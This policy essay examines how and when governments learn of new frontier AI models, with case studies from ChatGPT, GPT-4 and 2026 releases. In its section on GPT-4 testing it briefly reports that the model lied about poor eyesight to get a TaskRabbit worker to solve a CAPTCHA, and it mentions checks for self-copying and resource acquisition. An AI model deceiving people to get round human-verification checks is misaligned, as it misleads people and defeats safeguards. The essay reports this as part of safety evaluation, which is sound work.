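# When governments learn of AI advances only at launch: from ChatGPT to the 2026 encryption findings

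## How a government can be surprised by an AI model, and when notice would help

The companies that build the most capable AI models learn what a new model can do weeks or months before the public does, but governments have often found out only on launch day. This became a political question after OpenAI, an American AI company, opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Four years later, governments and developers are still working out who should hear about a new model, and how early. Earlier notice would sometimes have left officials better prepared. In other cases it would have come too late for them to do anything useful, or gone to an office with no power to act. Telling these cases apart depends on what counts as "knowing" about a model and how long governments need to act.

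### From training run to launch day

The models at issue are mostly frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make one. They first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to train a base model with broad knowledge on that data. In post-training, they refine the model with worked examples and rewards, alternating between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then add filters, tools and an interface, and deploy the system to their own staff or to outsiders.

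Developers begin to know more than governments about a model once the base model exists. Post-training produces test scores, which belong to the company. Some developers allow pre-release testing at this stage by a government body or another outside party. The developer's employees may also start using the model. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) define such internal use as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They point out that companies often run the internal version with fewer safeguards, sometimes as a "helpful-only" model that complies with any request. Employees can therefore see abilities that filters in the later product will block.

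The developer may then release the model to selected outsiders. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released one new model in two forms. According to the system card, the developer's account of a model's abilities and risks, Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it. Public launch is the day a developer announces a model and its abilities or opens it to outside users, whichever comes first, so a model can launch publicly when hardly anyone can try it.

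Once a model launches, officials can learn about it from users, researchers, journalists and rival companies, even if the developer doesn't cooperate. Kwon and Casper stress that officials have none of these sources when a model is used only inside the company. Regulators also need some information before they can demand more. A bill before the US Congress would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and the model itself, but officials would first have to know which company to ask. Barnett (2026) reaches the extreme conclusion in *The Closing Window* that, without some duty to report, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

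SB 53, a 2025 California law, begins to narrow the gap by requiring large developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from internal use of their models. Kwon and Casper object that regulators don't get the test data behind the summaries and can't check them independently. A model could also go from internal use to public announcement between two summaries. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, hugobowne's notes on that model's system card, Anthropic put an early version into internal use on 24 February 2026, and the card is dated 7 April, six weeks later. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report test scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner, and give regulators the sensitive details in confidence. They also propose that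 developers flag any sudden jump in a field such as hacking.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that companies usually announce a model weeks or months after its training ends. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1, an early "reasoning" model, secret for about ten months. Those figures come from *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay by Buck and Anders from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They think competition has since pushed companies to release sooner, and they guess that overall a job inside an AI company gives about 2.5 months of foresight. That guess is for a researcher who already hears a good deal of industry gossip, and the figure is probably higher for an official in an education ministry. They also expect delays to grow again if one company pulls far enough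 ahead to stop worrying about its rivals.

Developers' own knowledge of their models' abilities is patchy. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) showed that the average performance of models improves smoothly as they grow, while particular skills can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. At 13 billion the figure was 8%, and at 175 billion it was 80%. Even after training, a skill can stay hidden until somebody enters a request that calls for it, so a developer may be unaware of most of what its model can do and cannot give governments notice of abilities it has not looked for.

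### Four kinds of surprise

Officials can be right about one aspect of a model and badly wrong about another, so it helps to consider its capability, timing, uptake and consequences separately. The following cases are invented.

A capability surprise occurs when a government doesn't know that a model can do something. Suppose a tax office catches forged company accounts because forgers rarely make the figures agree across several years. A new model can write ten years of consistent accounts in a minute. Its developer saw this in testing two months ago, but the tax office first learns of it from a newspaper.

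Officials can be surprised by timing when they expect an AI ability but are wrong about when it will arrive. For example, a patent office might plan its hiring around a surge of machine-written applications in 2030, but the surge comes next spring.

Uptake surprise occurs when a government knows about a capability, or could have known, but misjudges how fast people will use it. For example, a city housing department tries a chatbot, finds that it drafts decent appeals against rent increases, and files a memo. Three months later, a tenants' group posts a how-to video and appeals rise fivefold.

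Officials may also foresee what a model can do, when it will launch and how many people will use it, and still miss the consequences. Suppose a health ministry welcomes a translation model that it knows hospitals will adopt. The hospitals let their interpreters go, the interpreters leave the profession, and the courts, which by law need a human interpreter, start postponing trials.

A developer could have informed the tax office with one letter, and the patent office almost as easily, since the developer knows its own plans and picks the launch date. It could have told the housing department much less. Buck and Anders recall that the reaction to ChatGPT seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who had worked on it. It is also hard to imagine anyone at an AI company thinking about court interpreters.

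### Notice, warning and access

People can mean different things when they say that a government "was warned". Advance notice is specific information about a particular model or finding that a government receives before public launch or disclosure, such as what a model finished last month can do. A general warning is a forecast that a kind of capability is coming, not tied to a finished model. Access is permission to use or test a model.

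A government can know about a model without being able to test it. The European Commission confirmed on 1 June 2026 that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land (2026), almost two months after the April launch. Officials in Brussels had known of the model since the launch but could not test it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for both notice and access, on a voluntary basis. As the law firm Pillsbury describes the order, developers may consult the government on whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model", which amounts to notice. They may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The public launch may come later than that limited release.

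A government's access to a model can also be too brief for it to learn much. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen compiled the testing periods that developers and testers have published, using an AI model for the search and checking some of the results by hand. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its launch in February 2026. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, had about a week with each. Apollo Research, a private tester, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such tests. These cases may not be typical,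 since many developers publish no dates. An agency may also have known of a model well before it could use it.

### When notice would make a difference

For notice to help, it has to reach somebody with authority over the matter. A testing institute that learns of a model's essay-writing skill cannot change a school examination, and every week it takes to pass the news on is a week the examiners lose. A useful measure has to exist as well. The agency must not have been about to start that measure anyway, say because a general warning had already persuaded it. And there has to be enough time:

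**D + C ≤ L + S**

D is the time the agency needs to decide, and C is the time it needs to carry out the decision. L is the lead time between when the agency hears and the public launch or disclosure. S is the delay between launch and serious effects.

A hypothetical examination authority hears ten weeks before a new model's launch that the model can write coursework examiners would mark as a strong pass, so L is 10. Pupils hand in their coursework twelve weeks after the launch, so S is 12. The authority therefore has 22 weeks to put a measure in place, compared with 12 if it had no notice.

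| Measure | Decide (D) | Carry out (C) | Total | In time without notice (12 weeks)? | In time with notice (22 weeks)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send guidance to teachers | 1 | 3 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Require pupils to write drafts in class | 2 | 14 | 16 | No | Yes |
| Replace coursework with a supervised exam | 4 | 26 | 30 | No | No |

A new form of assessment would solve the problem, but it takes six months to carry out and would be eight weeks late even with notice. The guidance would have gone out in time with or without notice. Only the classroom drafts depend on notice to be in time. In general, notice makes this difference only for measures whose total time is longer than S and no longer than L + S, a range as wide as the lead time. If the coursework were due 36 weeks after the launch, the authority could replace the assessment without any notice.

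The formula treats serious effects as arriving on one day. Where harm builds up gradually, a measure that comes eight weeks late is still better than one that comes eighteen weeks late, so notice has some value even when the inequality fails. Secrecy, however, makes notice less useful. If the developer speaks in confidence, the authority can decide and draft rules but cannot instruct thousands of schools before launch, so the schools' share of the work has to fit into S alone. If four of the 14 weeks for classroom drafts go on writing the rules and ten on getting schools ready, the plan still works, but narrowly, because the schools need ten of the 12 weeks in S.

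S can even be negative, because thieves may steal a model, or it may cause an accident, while only the company's employees are using it. Notice of a launch is no use to a government that wants a certain model never to exist. Barnett argues that once a developer has trained a model, nobody can reliably verify that it has deleted every copy.

Legislation is one of the slower ways for a government to respond. California's governor asked for expert advice on AI in September 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) came out in response the following June, and SB 53 became law that September, a year after the request. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. There is a reason for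 some of the slowness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks useless or harmful measures but waiting for proof leaves people exposed.

As for S, some dangers become serious only when people can run a comparable model outside the developer's control. A rough measure of that delay is how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, and its *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The four-month lag plus the 30 days of the American executive order gives a government about five months. A law that takes a year would therefore come about seven months too late. To act in time, legislators have to work from general warnings, which come early but are vague. Notice of a particular model suits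 measures that an agency can take within weeks on its own authority.

### Evidence for a "what if" question

Nobody can observe what a government would have done with information it never had. Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI policy should draw on historical cases, comparisons and simulation as well as observed harms. The inequality is a very simple model of this kind, and it is only as reliable as the numbers used in it.

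The most direct evidence comes from official emails, briefings and meeting notes that journalists and campaigners obtain under freedom-of-information laws. These records can show when an agency first heard of a model and what it did next. But they leave out phone calls, and officials can withhold or black out sensitive material, which is common in this field. In the United States, such information has become harder to get. The White House had still not published its framework for testing frontier models on 10 September 2026, a month after finalising it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later refused to give key documents on the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on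 AI Testing Framework*. The government's own testing centre has stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The lack of any record of a notice is therefore only weak evidence that nobody gave one.

Comparing agencies gets closer to answering the "what if" question. If a developer told one government about a model and a similar government learned of it from the announcement, the difference in what they did afterwards suggests how much notice helped. But developers choose whom to tell. They tend to pick agencies with technical staff and good contacts, which would probably have moved faster anyway, and the agency they tell may quietly pass the news to the other. Such a comparison is likely to make notice look more useful than it was.

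Cases in which officials were warned help show whether they act on what they hear. Much of the research on why they often fail to act concerns attacks and disasters unrelated to AI. These cases overrepresent ignored warnings, because inquiries follow catastrophes and there is usually no inquiry when a warning prevents one. Many of the old warnings were also general, and an official who ignored a forecast might still have acted if told about a finished model and its launch date.

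## What was known before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were launched

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it had spent almost four years giving general warnings about language models, programs that write by predicting the next word. The warnings were public, and some government officials heard them in person. Hardly anybody, at OpenAI or elsewhere, expected the public's response to ChatGPT.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

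In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the larger versions in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI hoped the nine-month delay would give researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to grow more suspicious of what it read.

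Governments also had those nine months, during which OpenAI staff spoke about GPT-2 in Congress and discussed misuse with defence and intelligence policymakers. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, gave a talk at the Global Engagement Center, a US State Department office that worked against foreign disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues also report that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 or similar models.

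Solaiman and colleagues also made a forecast in 2019 that fits ChatGPT rather well. At the time, people needed some skill in machine learning to run a language model. They expected better tools to bring in many more users, and they thought there was now an incentive to build a public service that produced text in bulk. They called misuse of such a service by unskilled people a substantial threat, but said they couldn't predict when it would come. An official who read this in 2019 would have known roughly what to prepare for, but not whether to be ready by 2020 or by 2030.

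A staged release also provides time to prepare only while the developer controls the model. Students reproduced GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it, and one group published its version. The developer of Stable Diffusion, a 2022 image generator, planned to offer the model only through a hosted service at first. Somebody leaked the model itself 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

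OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2, in May 2020. In one experiment, people tried to distinguish short news stories written by the largest version from those written by humans, and were right about 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. OpenAI offered GPT-3 to software developers through an API, which lets one program use another. Before ChatGPT, it also had models that followed plain instructions, as its cofounder John Schulman told Patel (2024) in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. In March 2022 it added GPT-3.5, the model underlying ChatGPT, to the API, and firms were already selling essay-writing tools built on OpenAI's models. For the eight months before ChatGPT's launch, a ministry with one programmer and a small budget could therefore have tried out most of what ChatGPT would later do.

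### What officials did with the early signals

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, warned in its final report that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI. The report was published in March 2021, 20 months before ChatGPT. The commissioners counted AI-driven disinformation among the threats, but their warning was general, and they were much more concerned with rivalry with China than with schools or offices.

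At least one person in the White House knew language models well. Ben Buchanan had co-written a 2021 study of how GPT-3 could help spread disinformation, and joined the administration the same year. Later, as President Biden's special adviser on AI, he told the Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that AI had been a priority since 2021, and pointed out that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights came before ChatGPT. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, ran a planning exercise in 2022 on how an AI arms race with China might go, according to Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* The scenarios included trade wars, real wars and possibly the arrival of human-level AI.

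Parts of the US government knew a good deal about AI, but mostly treated it as a matter of national security or civil rights. The European Union's 2021 draft AI law did not mention the type of model behind ChatGPT. Officials in charge of school examinations or unemployment offices had little reason to follow any of this.

In 2021, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, showed lawmakers DALL-E, which makes pictures from written descriptions, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). Clark, who had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, was also giving lawmakers tutorials on AI. According to an article Deccan Herald carried in December 2023, the audience at these sessions was almost always "just a few congressional aides", but lawmakers and aides packed the room after ChatGPT took off.

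It is easy to make too much of this story. The article gives no attendance figures, and the account apparently rests on the memory of Clark alone, whose company had recently hired two lobbying firms in Washington. He benefits from an account in which he was right early and Congress was slow. By then the White House had also called in Anthropic's chief executive, among others, to discuss AI, so some of the crowd may have come because of the company and not the subject. Even a few aides may be enough of an audience if they work for the right committee.

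The direction of the change is still believable, because Clark was not the only one to attract a large audience. The New York Times reported that 60 House members attended a dinner at the Capitol in May 2023, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, demonstrated ChatGPT for two and a half hours. Old calendars and sign-in sheets could show how much lawmakers' attention changed, but not how much they knew, since a lawmaker who skipped the tutorial may still have read about GPT-3 in a newspaper.

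OpenAI has presented the same pattern as useful. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that people and institutions need time to adjust to more capable AI, and that firsthand experience of the tools had brought them into the discussion more effectively than would have happened otherwise. On this view, a launch is a better warning than any briefing. Clark's empty rooms give this view some support. But an official who starts preparing on launch day has no lead time, and a developer that wants to launch anyway has an obvious reason to favor the argument.

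### OpenAI's expectations for ChatGPT

ChatGPT let anyone use a model that was already on sale, through a free web page. According to Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, people inside OpenAI saw it as a "research preview", a more polished version of two-year-old technology, and wanted the public's feedback to help fix its flaws. "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance," said Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on it. In The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), he recalled that it couldn't even do arithmetic.

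The best evidence of what staff expected is an office betting pool. Willison (2023) quotes The Atlantic's report that some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president later announced that it had reached a million users within five days, ten times that guess. Many other employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise that ChatGPT had launched. The betting pool is one employee's recollection rather than a company forecast, but it is consistent with what other people at OpenAI have said about those weeks.

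The board did not know either. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said in 2024 that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." Fortune (2024) reported the remark as part of her wider charge that Altman withheld information from the directors. Toner is not a neutral witness, since she voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and left the board when he returned. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board afterwards, rejected her account of events at the company. But on ChatGPT they answered that it was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months, which reads as a reason for not telling the board rather than a denial.

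The board's job was to hold OpenAI to its mission of safe and widely beneficial AI, so it had a stronger claim than any government to hear about a launch. If nobody thought ChatGPT important enough to mention to the directors, probably nobody thought of telling an education ministry either.

If OpenAI had briefed a government before launching ChatGPT, it could have given the launch date, described the web page and listed what the model did well and badly. It could not have warned of a million users in five days, because it didn't expect them. An honest letter would have announced a modest research preview with perhaps tens of thousands of users, and a sensible official would have filed it without acting on it. The letter might even have done harm, since an official who had seen OpenAI's low estimate could have been slower to believe the first reports from schools.

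OpenAI could still have sent a conditional warning, such as "we expect little interest, but if we are wrong, this is what people will be able to do." Its own staff had written in 2019 that easier tools would widen the use of language models, and ChatGPT was a much easier tool. By March 2023 the company had acknowledged this, writing that a quiet launch may do little to dampen excitement when people can easily access the new abilities.

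### The seven months of GPT-4

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it had already been testing a much stronger model, GPT-4, for more than three months. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI launched it on 14 March 2023. The comparison with GPT-4 may be one reason ChatGPT looked so modest to people inside the company.

Fortune (2023) reported that it had been common knowledge for at least a year that OpenAI was working on a model called GPT-4, but people could only guess at what it would do. Altman did not help them, and in January 2023 he publicly called the rumour mill around the model "a ridiculous thing".

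In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test early versions of GPT-4 for dangers and flaws, and it says more than 50 gave early feedback. Their fields included cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risks, economics, law, education and healthcare. Some compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about unconventional weapons, and in some cases it saved them several hours of research. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The versions it received, which did not include the final one, could not. During these tests, the model claimed to have poor eyesight to get a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a "prove you are human" puzzle.

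OpenAI chose these testers itself. It acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking, Western countries and that the way it found them favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. A year earlier, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, had proposed that a neutral board or federal auditors decide who got early access to a new model. That would have given officials access before launch, or at least a say in who had it.

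OpenAI also hired forecasters with good track records to predict how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect the race between AI developers. They expected the race to slow if OpenAI waited another six months and kept publicity low, but OpenAI launched in March anyway. Some businesses evidently knew about GPT-4 before the launch too, because on launch day Fortune (2023) reported that Stripe, Duolingo and Khan Academy, an education charity, would build it into their products. None of these accounts mentions an education ministry.

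### Governments that heard early

One government was involved in GPT-4 before the launch. Iceland's president and several ministers met Altman on a visit to the United States in spring 2022, hoping to preserve Icelandic in a digital world dominated by English. According to the Government of Iceland's launch-day press release, *Head start for Icelandic*, Icelandic became the first language other than English to feature in GPT-4's development. Forty volunteers organised by the Reykjavik company Miðeind had been training the model for some weeks before the launch.

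OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* describes how GPT-4 produced four answers to a question, and a volunteer picked the best and corrected it. About a hundred such examples were enough to get results, whereas Miðeind had earlier tried 300,000 examples on a GPT-3 model and been disappointed. GPT-4 still made grammatical mistakes after the first round.

The Icelandic government therefore got advance notice, and access for people working on its behalf, by asking for help with a particular problem. The press release covers only language technology, and it's unclear whether anyone in Reykjavik told the people who run Iceland's schools or cyber defences.

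Members of the US Congress also heard about GPT-4 at least six weeks before its launch. In January 2023 Altman "previewed GPT-4" and answered questions at a breakfast that the Aspen Institute organised for them, according to The New York Times. "Previewed" could mean a live demonstration or a brief description. The only detail the newspaper gives is his assurance that the new model had better security features.

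The breakfast shows how little this kind of notice can achieve. It was off the record, so the lawmakers could not openly pass what they learned to an agency, and Congress does very little in six weeks. *ChatGPT creator Sam Altman visits Washington to meet lawmakers* (Albergotti, 2023) reported on Altman's meetings that same week, based on people familiar with them. It covered ChatGPT and OpenAI's plans for human-level AI but did not mention GPT-4.

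OpenAI described its testers as researchers and industry professionals. The American and British testing institutes did not yet exist. The company may have informed a government agency privately, but these accounts contain no record of it.

### An uptake surprise and a capability surprise

The main surprise of ChatGPT for governments was how many people started using it within a week, which OpenAI had not foreseen either. Many officials were astonished by the ability itself, since they had never seen a language model at work, but that ability had been on sale for eight months, and OpenAI had been talking about ChatGPT's predecessors in Congress since 2019. The timing was also a surprise, because nobody had dated the 2019 forecast, but knowing the date in advance would have helped very little while everyone expected a small launch.

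GPT-4's capabilities surprised nearly every government. Its timing matched the rumours, and ChatGPT had already shown that there was demand. OpenAI even limited access at first to paying subscribers and people on a waiting list. Officials had no description of what the model could do, though OpenAI could have given them one.

How much time that would have given them depends on how good a description they needed. The exam results that OpenAI published with GPT-4 came almost entirely from versions of the model dated 23 February and 1 March 2023, less than three weeks before the launch. One result, for a biology olympiad, came from a version dated 16 December. The invented examination authority from the previous section had 12 weeks between the launch and its coursework deadline. If it had waited for the scores OpenAI later published, it would have had under 15 weeks, enough to send guidance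 to teachers but not to move drafting into the classroom. Word in mid-December would have given it 24 weeks, enough to move the drafting. Replacing coursework with a supervised exam takes 30 weeks, so OpenAI would have had to write in the autumn, soon after training ended. The company could probably have run the exams by then, since it found that the later fine-tuning barely changed the scores.

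## How governments responded to ChatGPT and GPT-4, November 2022 to mid-2023

Most governments took between two and six months to respond to ChatGPT, although some schools banned it within weeks. Officials usually cited press coverage, public interest or a leak of users' data, and rarely anything they had found out about the model's abilities. The European Union had a harder problem because it was already well into writing an AI law, and its original draft had no provisions for this kind of model.

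### The first six months

The table lists early national responses, counting days from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022.

| Date in 2023 | Day | Response | Reason or aim that officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 32–62 | British science officials complete an assessment of AI | Rapid progress and "widespread attention" |
| 16 February | 78 | Australian officials ask their minister to commission a report | Public awareness and media coverage |
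| 30 March | 120 | Italy orders OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data | Media coverage, a data leak and breaches of privacy law |
| 11 April | 132 | The United States asks for public comments on regulating AI | AI should work as claimed and do no harm |
| 11 April | 132 | China publishes draft rules on generative AI | Content should reflect "core socialist values" |
| 24 April | 145 | Britain announces a taskforce | Building and adopting safe AI models |
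| May | 152–182 | The White House meets the heads of four AI companies | Making their systems safer |

The British assessment was the earliest of these and paid the most attention to capability. The Government Office for Science's *Rapid Technology Assessment* (2023) stated that AI's ability to generate new content had "increased dramatically in 2022". It listed ChatGPT as one of four examples, and work on the assessment may well have started before ChatGPT launched.

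Several governments acted on 11 April. Besides the American and Chinese announcements, the French privacy regulator said it was investigating complaints about ChatGPT and the Spanish one asked for a joint European discussion, according to Rappler, a Philippine news site. The French and Spanish regulators seem to have been reacting more to Italy's order, issued 12 days earlier, than to the stronger model, GPT-4, released exactly four weeks earlier. They were concerned with personal data, as Italy had been.

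China needed notice from OpenAI less than other countries did. ChatGPT was not available there, and the draft rules mattered mainly for Chinese companies such as Baidu and Alibaba, which had similar systems.

After the May meeting, the White House asked the leaders of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to draw up safety rules for themselves, so the companies wrote the first draft. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in the article Deccan Herald carried that Microsoft sent in suggestions and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, returned them with instructions to add more promises. The companies' voluntary commitments followed in July. Smith called the method "brilliant" because officials working alone might have come up with impractical ideas.

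Britain wanted its own technical knowledge, so it started a taskforce with £100 million to work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT. The taskforce later grew into UK AISI. Even so, the think tank Onward argued in *Generative AI Revolution* (May 2023) that the consequences for policy and politics had "yet to be fully recognised".

### The Australian briefs

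A brief to Ed Husic, Australia's industry and science minister, gives the clearest view of how a ministry first took notice of ChatGPT. It is the second document in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Launch of the Responsible AI Index Report by the Gradient Institute* (2023), a file released under freedom-of-information law. Officials marked the brief "Urgent" and asked Husic to commission a rapid report on AI. They began by telling him that ChatGPT had led to "growing community awareness" of generative AI, and that the media were focusing on job security and the integrity of academic qualifications. They wrote "Nil" under "Data referenced" and did not mention trying the chatbot.

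The department blacked out the next point and part of the one after it, citing an exemption for Cabinet papers, so officials may have had further reasons. They proposed a review of no more than 1,500 words that would take four to six weeks. They wanted to know the opportunities and risks over two, five and ten years, and what other rich countries had done since the launch. Genevieve Bell, the professor they had in mind to sponsor the report, cautioned that everyone was "a bit exuberant" and that the longer-term questions would be much harder to answer.

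Husic's draft letter asked for the report by the end of April. It came out on 1 June, 183 days after ChatGPT's launch, alongside a government discussion paper. ACOLA (2023), which prepared the report, welcomed the discussion paper as timely. Eight months after the launch, the government was still working out how to regulate the technology, according to Capital Brief's *How ChatGPT set off alarm bells inside the Albanese government*.

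On 17 March, three days after GPT-4's launch, the same Department of Industry, Science and Resources sent Husic a "Routine" brief about a survey of how responsibly Australian organisations were using AI. Officials planned to use the survey to measure the success of their policies. The survey had closed on 9 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT was released.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet knew little more. Its officials acknowledged in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and ChatGPT* (2023), a set of talking points from day 75, that nobody had done a cybersecurity review of ChatGPT and that the national cyber agency had given them no guidance on it. A version stamped 7 August has the same answers, although the stamp may only be the print date.

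For parliamentary hearings in May, the department prepared a longer brief on security. The brief cited "open source reporting", meaning published sources, as evidence that criminals were using ChatGPT to write malicious code. At one point it called OpenAI "OpenGPT". Its one specific concern about capability was that voice-cloning AI might get past the voice checks that the tax office and the benefits agency use to identify callers. Early notice of a better voice model could have been valuable because the two agencies would have known which security check to change.

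A letter about ChatGPT would have been harder to route. According to the brief, six departments and agencies had a part in AI policy and none led it. The industry department coordinated advice on AI, so the letter would probably have ended up there. But that department could have commissioned 1,500 words on language models at any time since GPT-3 went on sale.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that names, email addresses and the last four digits and expiry dates of payment cards might also have been visible. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, used an emergency power to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users.

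Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, attribute the investigation to the leak and to months of "vast media coverage". The regulator, the Garante, referred to the media at the start of the order, and its later decision on the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), traces the inquiry to press reports of the bug.

Once they looked, they found four other problems. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, it had no proper legal basis for training models on that data, ChatGPT made false statements about real people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. The false statements came from the model's weaknesses, but the other three problems would have been the same with a much worse chatbot.

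The regulators moved quickly from then on. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions and gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet the first seven. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met them, and ChatGPT became available in Italy again that day. The company had published a fuller privacy notice, given people a form to object to the use of their data, and added a screen that asked users' ages. To correct false statements, it could offer only a form, an email address and further research.

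OpenAI made these changes in 17 days. If the Garante had asked for them a month before launch, Italian users could have had them from the first day. The first draft of OpenAI's data protection impact assessment is dated 24 February 2023, twelve weeks after the launch. European law requires such an assessment before risky processing begins, so a regulator that knew ChatGPT was coming could have asked to see one.

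The Garante was also willing to act against chatbots. In February it had stopped Replika, a "virtual friend" app, from processing Italians' data, as Data Protection Report's *Italian Garante bans Chat GPT from processing personal data* (2023) noted. It did not act against ChatGPT for another two months, although anyone could have opened the website and seen that it did not check ages. The regulators had the means to find out but no reason to look, and a letter announcing a small research preview might not have given them one.

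Their legal authority was also uncertain. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a Rome court annulled the decision in March 2026. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the judges held that Italy had no right to judge the company. OpenAI had made the changes required by the emergency order nearly three years before the annulment.

### Capability or publicity

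Before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI was already selling programmers access to a closely related model. Australia's urgent ministerial brief and Italy's emergency order came only after OpenAI made the technology available to the public on a free web page. *ChatGPT in the Public Sector*, an April 2023 paper by the EU Council's research staff, also identified public access as the main novelty, because no other company had opened such a versatile system to people on this scale. The staff added that GPT-3 was by then neither the largest nor the most accurate language model.

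GPT-4 was a large advance in capability, but these documents contain little about it. The Italian order does not mention it, and neither do the parts of the May security brief that Australia released, although they refer to "new iterations of AI".

Officials may have been right to react to publicity, since it was often their first evidence of how many people were using the system. ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023. A missing age check or a leak matters far more at that scale than it would among a few thousand programmers. These agencies eventually moved quickly, but they would probably have reacted less to news of a new capability, because they were responding to widespread use, which came only after launch.

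### The AI Act before ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 after three years of expert advice, and Margrethe Vestager, the EU's head of digital policy, called it "future-proof". The Commission had decided the year before to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, because it considered AI neither good nor bad in itself. Companies selling AI for hiring, school admissions or policing would have to meet strict requirements because those uses were on a "high-risk" list, which did not include general-purpose models. The proposal's only mention of chatbots was that they needed "minimum transparency obligations", according to Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (2023).

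Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who advised the Commission, had told officials otherwise. When they sent him a draft, he returned 20 pages of comments. He objected that anything missing from the list of high-risk uses would not count, which left out most AI systems. Other experts also recalled recommending that the law cover systems with a range of uses, as Firstpost's *ChatGPT shakes up European Union's plans to regulate artificial intelligence* reported in March 2023.

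These people were speaking after ChatGPT had proved them right, but governments had noticed the gap before it launched. The Council, in which the national governments negotiate, adopted its own version of the Act on 6 December 2022, six days after the launch, with new provisions on general-purpose AI that governments had agreed on before ChatGPT came out. According to the Council of the EU's press release, *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems that could become part of a high-risk one. The governments left the decision about which requirements would apply, and in what form, to a later set of detailed rules that would follow a consultation and an impact assessment.

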